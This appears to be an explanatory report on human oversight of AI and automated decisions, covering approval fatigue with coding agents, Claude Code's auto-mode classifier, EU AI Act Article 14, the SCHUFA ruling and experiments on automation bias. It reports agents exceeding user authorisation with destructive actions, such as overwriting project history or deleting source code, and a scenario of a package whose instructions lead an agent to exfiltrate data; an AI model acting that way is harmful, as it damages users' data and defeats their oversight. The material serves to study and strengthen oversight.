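| Time for 500 requests | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Chance of stopping the harmful one | 60% | 5% |

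Careful reading takes 75 more minutes than glancing and raises the chance of stopping the harmful request by 55 percentage points, which works out to about two and a quarter hours of extra reading for each harmful request stopped. Glancing is the better policy if the harm is an overwritten file that takes ten minutes to restore, but careful reading is worth the time if a company could lose its customer records. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, 31% were easy to repair and 40% involved a permanent loss.

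The rarity of harmful requests can therefore justify giving routine requests little attention, but it does not justify reviewing every request equally briefly. Rarity also explains why attention declines during a session only if developers are still learning how rare harmful requests are. Someone who already knows that one request in 500 is harmful learns almost nothing from seeing 50 harmless ones. A level of attention that is sensible for the developer may also be bad for others, because the developer spends the time on reviews while an employer or customer may suffer the loss.

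### Fewer and better-informed decisions

One response is to ask people for approval less often and give them more information each time. An agent could present a plan before it starts, or complete a batch of work and list everything it changed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, though this is only a correlation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests in current products show much less, typically a single-line command.

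Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained on hold for the user to review, but the test did not show whether users would have spotted the damage. Holding back changes cannot undo a leak. Once an agent has sent a password to an attacker, the user can only change the password, so the system still has to ask the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

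In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Planted errors could also help by making problems less rare. With one planted in every 50 requests, a developer who sees 500 would have about 11 problems to find instead of one. However, this is a position paper, and its proposals need testing with people who supervise coding agents. Planted errors would also add interruptions, which developers already find too frequent.

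### Letting a classifier handle routine checks

The other response is to let software make most of the decisions, as auto mode does. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action it should block. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decisions to the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

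An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions when Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. At that rate, it would mistakenly block about two of the 500 requests in the example. At the 89% rate from the experiment with testers, the classifier would stop the harmful request about nine times in ten. So roughly a third of its blocks would be correct, and the developer would have no routine requests to read.

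But the classifier also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Yan notes that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found misses when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

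A classifier, like a person, can also miss a harmful command because the command does not reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove a few leftovers in one project and all the source code in another. They built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way. With auto mode, running on a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses, 63% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy and examines what changed, the figure fell to 7%. Their system blocked only 2% of matching harmless tasks. The tasks suited their system, and an attacker could write code that is harmless in the copy and does its damage later. Still, a person could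 use the same information. A developer who might approve an obscure command would probably stop if warned that it would delete the source code.

The number of misses also depends on how much work agents do. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86%, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before it let through more in total than the testers would. This could happen if developers leave several agents running for hours because they no longer have to answer requests.

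The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but wants more independent evidence that auto mode does. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test, using a tool that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable, so that a mistaken approval by a person or a classifier does less damage.

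## Designing and requiring oversight: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union makes human oversight a legal duty for some uses of AI, though a software firm can usually decide for itself how closely people supervise its coding agents. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classes a system as "high-risk" if it helps make decisions in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, and it mentions automation bias by name.

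### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys software for reading scans is a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

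- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it may be dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the individual overseer or sets a share of errors the overseer must catch.

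None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used in listed areas, such as hiring or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
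| On the market before those dates | Only if its design later changes significantly |
| On the market before those dates, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same regulation did not change the wording of Article 14, but it relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

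Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act's explanatory note, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

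How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each rejects 60% of false matches. If their errors are independent, together they reject 84%, but if the same lookalikes fool both, they reject only 60%. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, pairs made as many errors as students working alone. A second check also means rejecting more correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of these, two people with independent errors reject 19%.

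### Awareness and competence

Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study, the physicians who read flawed advice from ChatGPT and the students who used Skitka's simulator still made many errors after being warned or trained.

Competence seems to help more, at least when overseers can check the output against something else, as the senior radiology residents could with their written reports. Article 26 requires "necessary support" but does not define it. This could include independent evidence and the time to examine it.

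Article 14 also warns overseers about relying on a system too much but not about relying on it too little. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied used their authority to overrule a risk score and made worse decisions as a result. A deployer could satisfy every item on the list above with overseers like these.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the evidence that current AI tools encourage automation bias is still early. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. An override form therefore favours the AI's recommendation if an official can accept it with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

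### Can oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some emphasise an official's discretion to overrule it, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a biased risk score by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the software company can blame the judge.

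Green would keep human oversight of government algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. An algorithm that violates basic rights would fail at the first step, even if a person signs the final decision.

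The evidence supports Green's first claim if the emphasis is on "reliably". Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did limit the damage from a faulty score, and a few bail judges improved on the scores they were given, but an agency could not have known this in advance. The second claim is harder to test because it requires knowing whether agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised human oversight.

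One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit can ask an official for reasons, point out a fact missing from the records and request a new decision. A court can also hold a named official responsible. Green accepts part of this: he thinks justice in individual cases requires human judgement about ethics and context.

These are good reasons to involve a person even if that person catches few errors, but they justify only some kinds of oversight. An official who approves 200 recommendations an hour has no time to hear an objection. It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no real chance to change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

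### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law already limits how far an organisation can rely on a nominal human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how this applies to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrets.

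SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

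The ruling does not ban credit scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

The Court set no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement does not prove that staff draw strongly on a score, since the judge in Dane County mostly agreed even with recommendations the judge had not seen. A more informative test would give loan officers the same application with different scores and measure how often their decision changes. The ruling could also lead lenders to encourage staff to overrule scores more often, whether or not this improves their decisions, to show that staff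 do not draw strongly on them.

### Do people improve on the machine?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 results, the combination performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that the losses were mainly in decision tasks, and cite a 2021 review of 53 articles in which people assisted by an algorithm performed best in only 16.

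Vaccaro's team found that people and AI together tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. People with AI also usually did better than people alone. So an office that relies on its staff will probably benefit from adding a good tool, but an office that adds a human check to a tool more accurate than its staff will probably reduce its average accuracy. As AI systems improve, more offices will be in the second position. Even so, a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may be well worth having if they spoil ten trivial decisions but stop one disastrous one.

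The average also covers many badly designed combinations. McLaughlin and Spiess tested better designs in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant made hiring decisions on 25 fictional applicants, whose quality depended on their job and personality type. Participants knew the job, and the algorithm had data on the personality type. Every engineer was a good applicant, so participants needed no help with them.

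| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Based on all applicants | 76.2% |
| Based on all applicants, with no advice in uncertain cases | 78.8% |
| Based only on non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Based only on non-engineers, with no advice in uncertain cases | 80.1% |

An algorithm deciding alone could get at most 76% of decisions right. The most successful recommendations ignored engineers and gave the best advice for everyone else. Some were wrong for engineers, but participants often recognised this and hired the engineers anyway. The algorithm that makes the best decisions alone is therefore not necessarily the best adviser.

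The game made this unusually easy because participants had a chart showing exactly how job and personality type determined quality. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received recommendations misunderstood how their algorithm worked, and among those 376 the differences between designs were mostly too uncertain to count as evidence. A real employer would also have to find out which applicants its managers already judge well.

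### Explanations

An overseer who can see why a system gave an answer might notice when the reason is bad. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a test of this idea with 457 hospital clinicians, who assessed nine fictional patients for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 without. The explanations were heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. For some patients, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

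Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed their accuracy.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that the biased model significantly reduced clinicians' accuracy even when they had explanations. The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. A heat map may show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the clinician has to realise what that means.

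Explanations in words can work better, depending on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the American law-school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly.

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
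|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people use its right answers and reject its wrong ones, and this group did better than the AI alone. This may be because readers can check a written argument against the text of the question. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

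In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people tried to solve visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to about 50%. The explanation did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more confident. An organisation that asks its staff whether they find explanations useful could easily mistake this confidence for better oversight.

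### Displays of confidence

Showing a system's confidence in each answer could direct people's attention to the doubtful ones. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 289 online participants, who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw its answer with a confidence level agreed with it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They were right in 72.0% of cases, almost the same as people without AI (72.1%).

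Ma and colleagues argue that people need to know how likely they are to be right themselves, as well as how confident the AI is. Advice from an AI that is 65% confident is worth considering for someone who would be right 50% of the time, but not for someone who would be right 90% of the time. To estimate each person's chance of being right, the researchers had everyone make 20 predictions alone. They inferred each person's decision rules, let the person correct them, and tested the rules on similar cases with known answers.

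Three interfaces then used these estimates. The first showed how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. The second asked people to answer first when they were more likely than the AI to be right. The third hid the AI's answer in those cases but still showed its explanation. Accuracy rose to between 75.4% and 76.7%, mainly because people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Only the second interface was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone.

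The third interface also hid some right answers that would have helped people. People found the other two more complex than a plain confidence display, and 14 of the 59 who saw an estimate of their own accuracy doubted it. The method needs many past decisions with known outcomes, which a benefits office may have but a judge usually does not.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another option is to give advice only when the person seems to need it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) used data from an experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would break the conditions of their release. In 36% of cases, a person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made about a third of these first estimates less accurate.

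Noti and Chen trained a second algorithm to predict when advice would help, then tested it with 1,096 online participants. Each person estimated the risk for 50 defendants. One group always saw the first algorithm's estimate after making their own, while another saw it only when the second algorithm predicted it would help, which was in 37% of cases. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the conditions.

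| | No advice | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (higher is better) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| Would have complied, but rated high risk | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| Broke the conditions, but rated low risk | 36% | 42% | 51% |

Selective advice was the most accurate overall. If 30 of 100 defendants would break their conditions, selective advice would wrongly label about 11 fewer people as high risk than constant advice would, but it would miss about three more of the 30. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs unnecessary detention against missed appearances and new crimes.

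Among participants who received advice at random times, those who saw it less often also followed it more. This could be useful when the advice is good, but it makes each wrong recommendation more dangerous. An overseer who sees only some of a system's output is also less likely to notice that the system has begun to malfunction, and detecting malfunctions is one of the abilities Article 14 is meant to protect.

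### Planted errors

The designs above are meant to improve judgement, while planted errors mainly measure whether people are paying attention. Airport security has used this method for years. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, records whether the screener reports them and then reveals that they were fake.

Planted cases may also improve detection by making problems less rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A 2007 follow-up found that short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But rarity had mainly affected how readily people reported a target, not how well they could distinguish one. Planted cases are therefore likely to cause more false alarms too, with overseers rejecting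 more good advice.

These experiments did not involve AI advice. The closest evidence comes from Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's process-control simulation, where people who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of its later diagnoses. Planted errors also take up staff time, and an organisation must make sure none affects a real person. Staff who find out that managers are testing them may resent it, or learn to spot the tests and be less careful the rest of the time.

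### A test to run before relying on a human check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can show that a system has a stop button and that staff attended a course. An organisation has to observe staff at work to find out whether they correct the system's errors.

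Take a public office that plans to use software to recommend whether people qualify for a benefit. Before adopting it, the office could select 2,000 past applications at random and ask experts to establish the right answer for each without seeing the software's recommendation. One group of staff would then decide the applications alone. Another would decide the same applications with the software, in the planned workflow and with a normal workload. Chance should determine who is in each group. The office would measure:

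| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Error rate of the software (*e*) | Wrong recommendations ÷ all recommendations |
| Catch rate (*c*) | Wrong recommendations that staff corrected ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Spoil rate (*s*) | Right recommendations that staff wrongly overruled ÷ all right recommendations |
| Unaided accuracy | Share of cases that staff without the software got right |
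| Time | Average minutes per case, with and without the software |

The catch rate alone is not enough. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and staff correct 40% of its errors but wrongly overrule 4% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, they would repair 20 decisions and spoil 38. The human check would make the results worse unless the repaired errors were more serious than the new ones. The office can include this in the calculation:

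$$\text{net benefit per case} = e\,c\,B - (1-e)\,s\,H - T$$

Here *B* is the benefit of correcting one of the software's errors, *H* is the harm of spoiling a right answer, and *T* is the cost of the time spent checking. If wrongly refusing a poor family is three times as harmful as wrongly approving an application, and staff corrected only wrongful refusals and introduced only wrongful approvals, the 20 corrections are worth 60 units and the 38 new errors do 38 units of harm. The check is then worthwhile if the staff time costs less than the remaining 22 units.

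Comparing staff who use the software with those who don't shows whether the advice itself is causing the missed errors. If staff without the software get 70% of the cases it gets wrong right, but staff with it correct only 40% of them, automation bias probably accounts for much of the difference. The office should calculate the share of errors that staff catch separately for wrong recommendations and for problems the software failed to flag, and for different groups of applicants. An overall average could hide the fact that the check works well for everyone except people with unusual documents.

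With a 5% error rate, 2,000 cases would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points, or less precisely if only a few staff take part. Adding extra errors would make the test cheaper, but staff who keep finding mistakes will look harder for them than they would in ordinary work. A better way to get more data is to mix a few of the software's real past errors into the normal workload after launch, with safeguards to stop those decisions from taking effect.

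If the office also justifies the human check as a way for people to contest decisions, it should test that separately, because a reviewer who is poor at spotting the software's errors unprompted may still be good at recognising one when an applicant points it out. The office could give staff past appeals in which the applicant supplied a new fact, and measure how often they changed the decision when the fact justified a change.

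The office should decide in advance what results would be good enough, and repeat the test after a few months and whenever the software changes significantly. If the catch rate is too low, telling staff to overrule the software more often would probably also raise the spoil rate. The office would do better to give staff evidence the software did not use, or not to use the software for the kinds of case where its errors are hardest to see.
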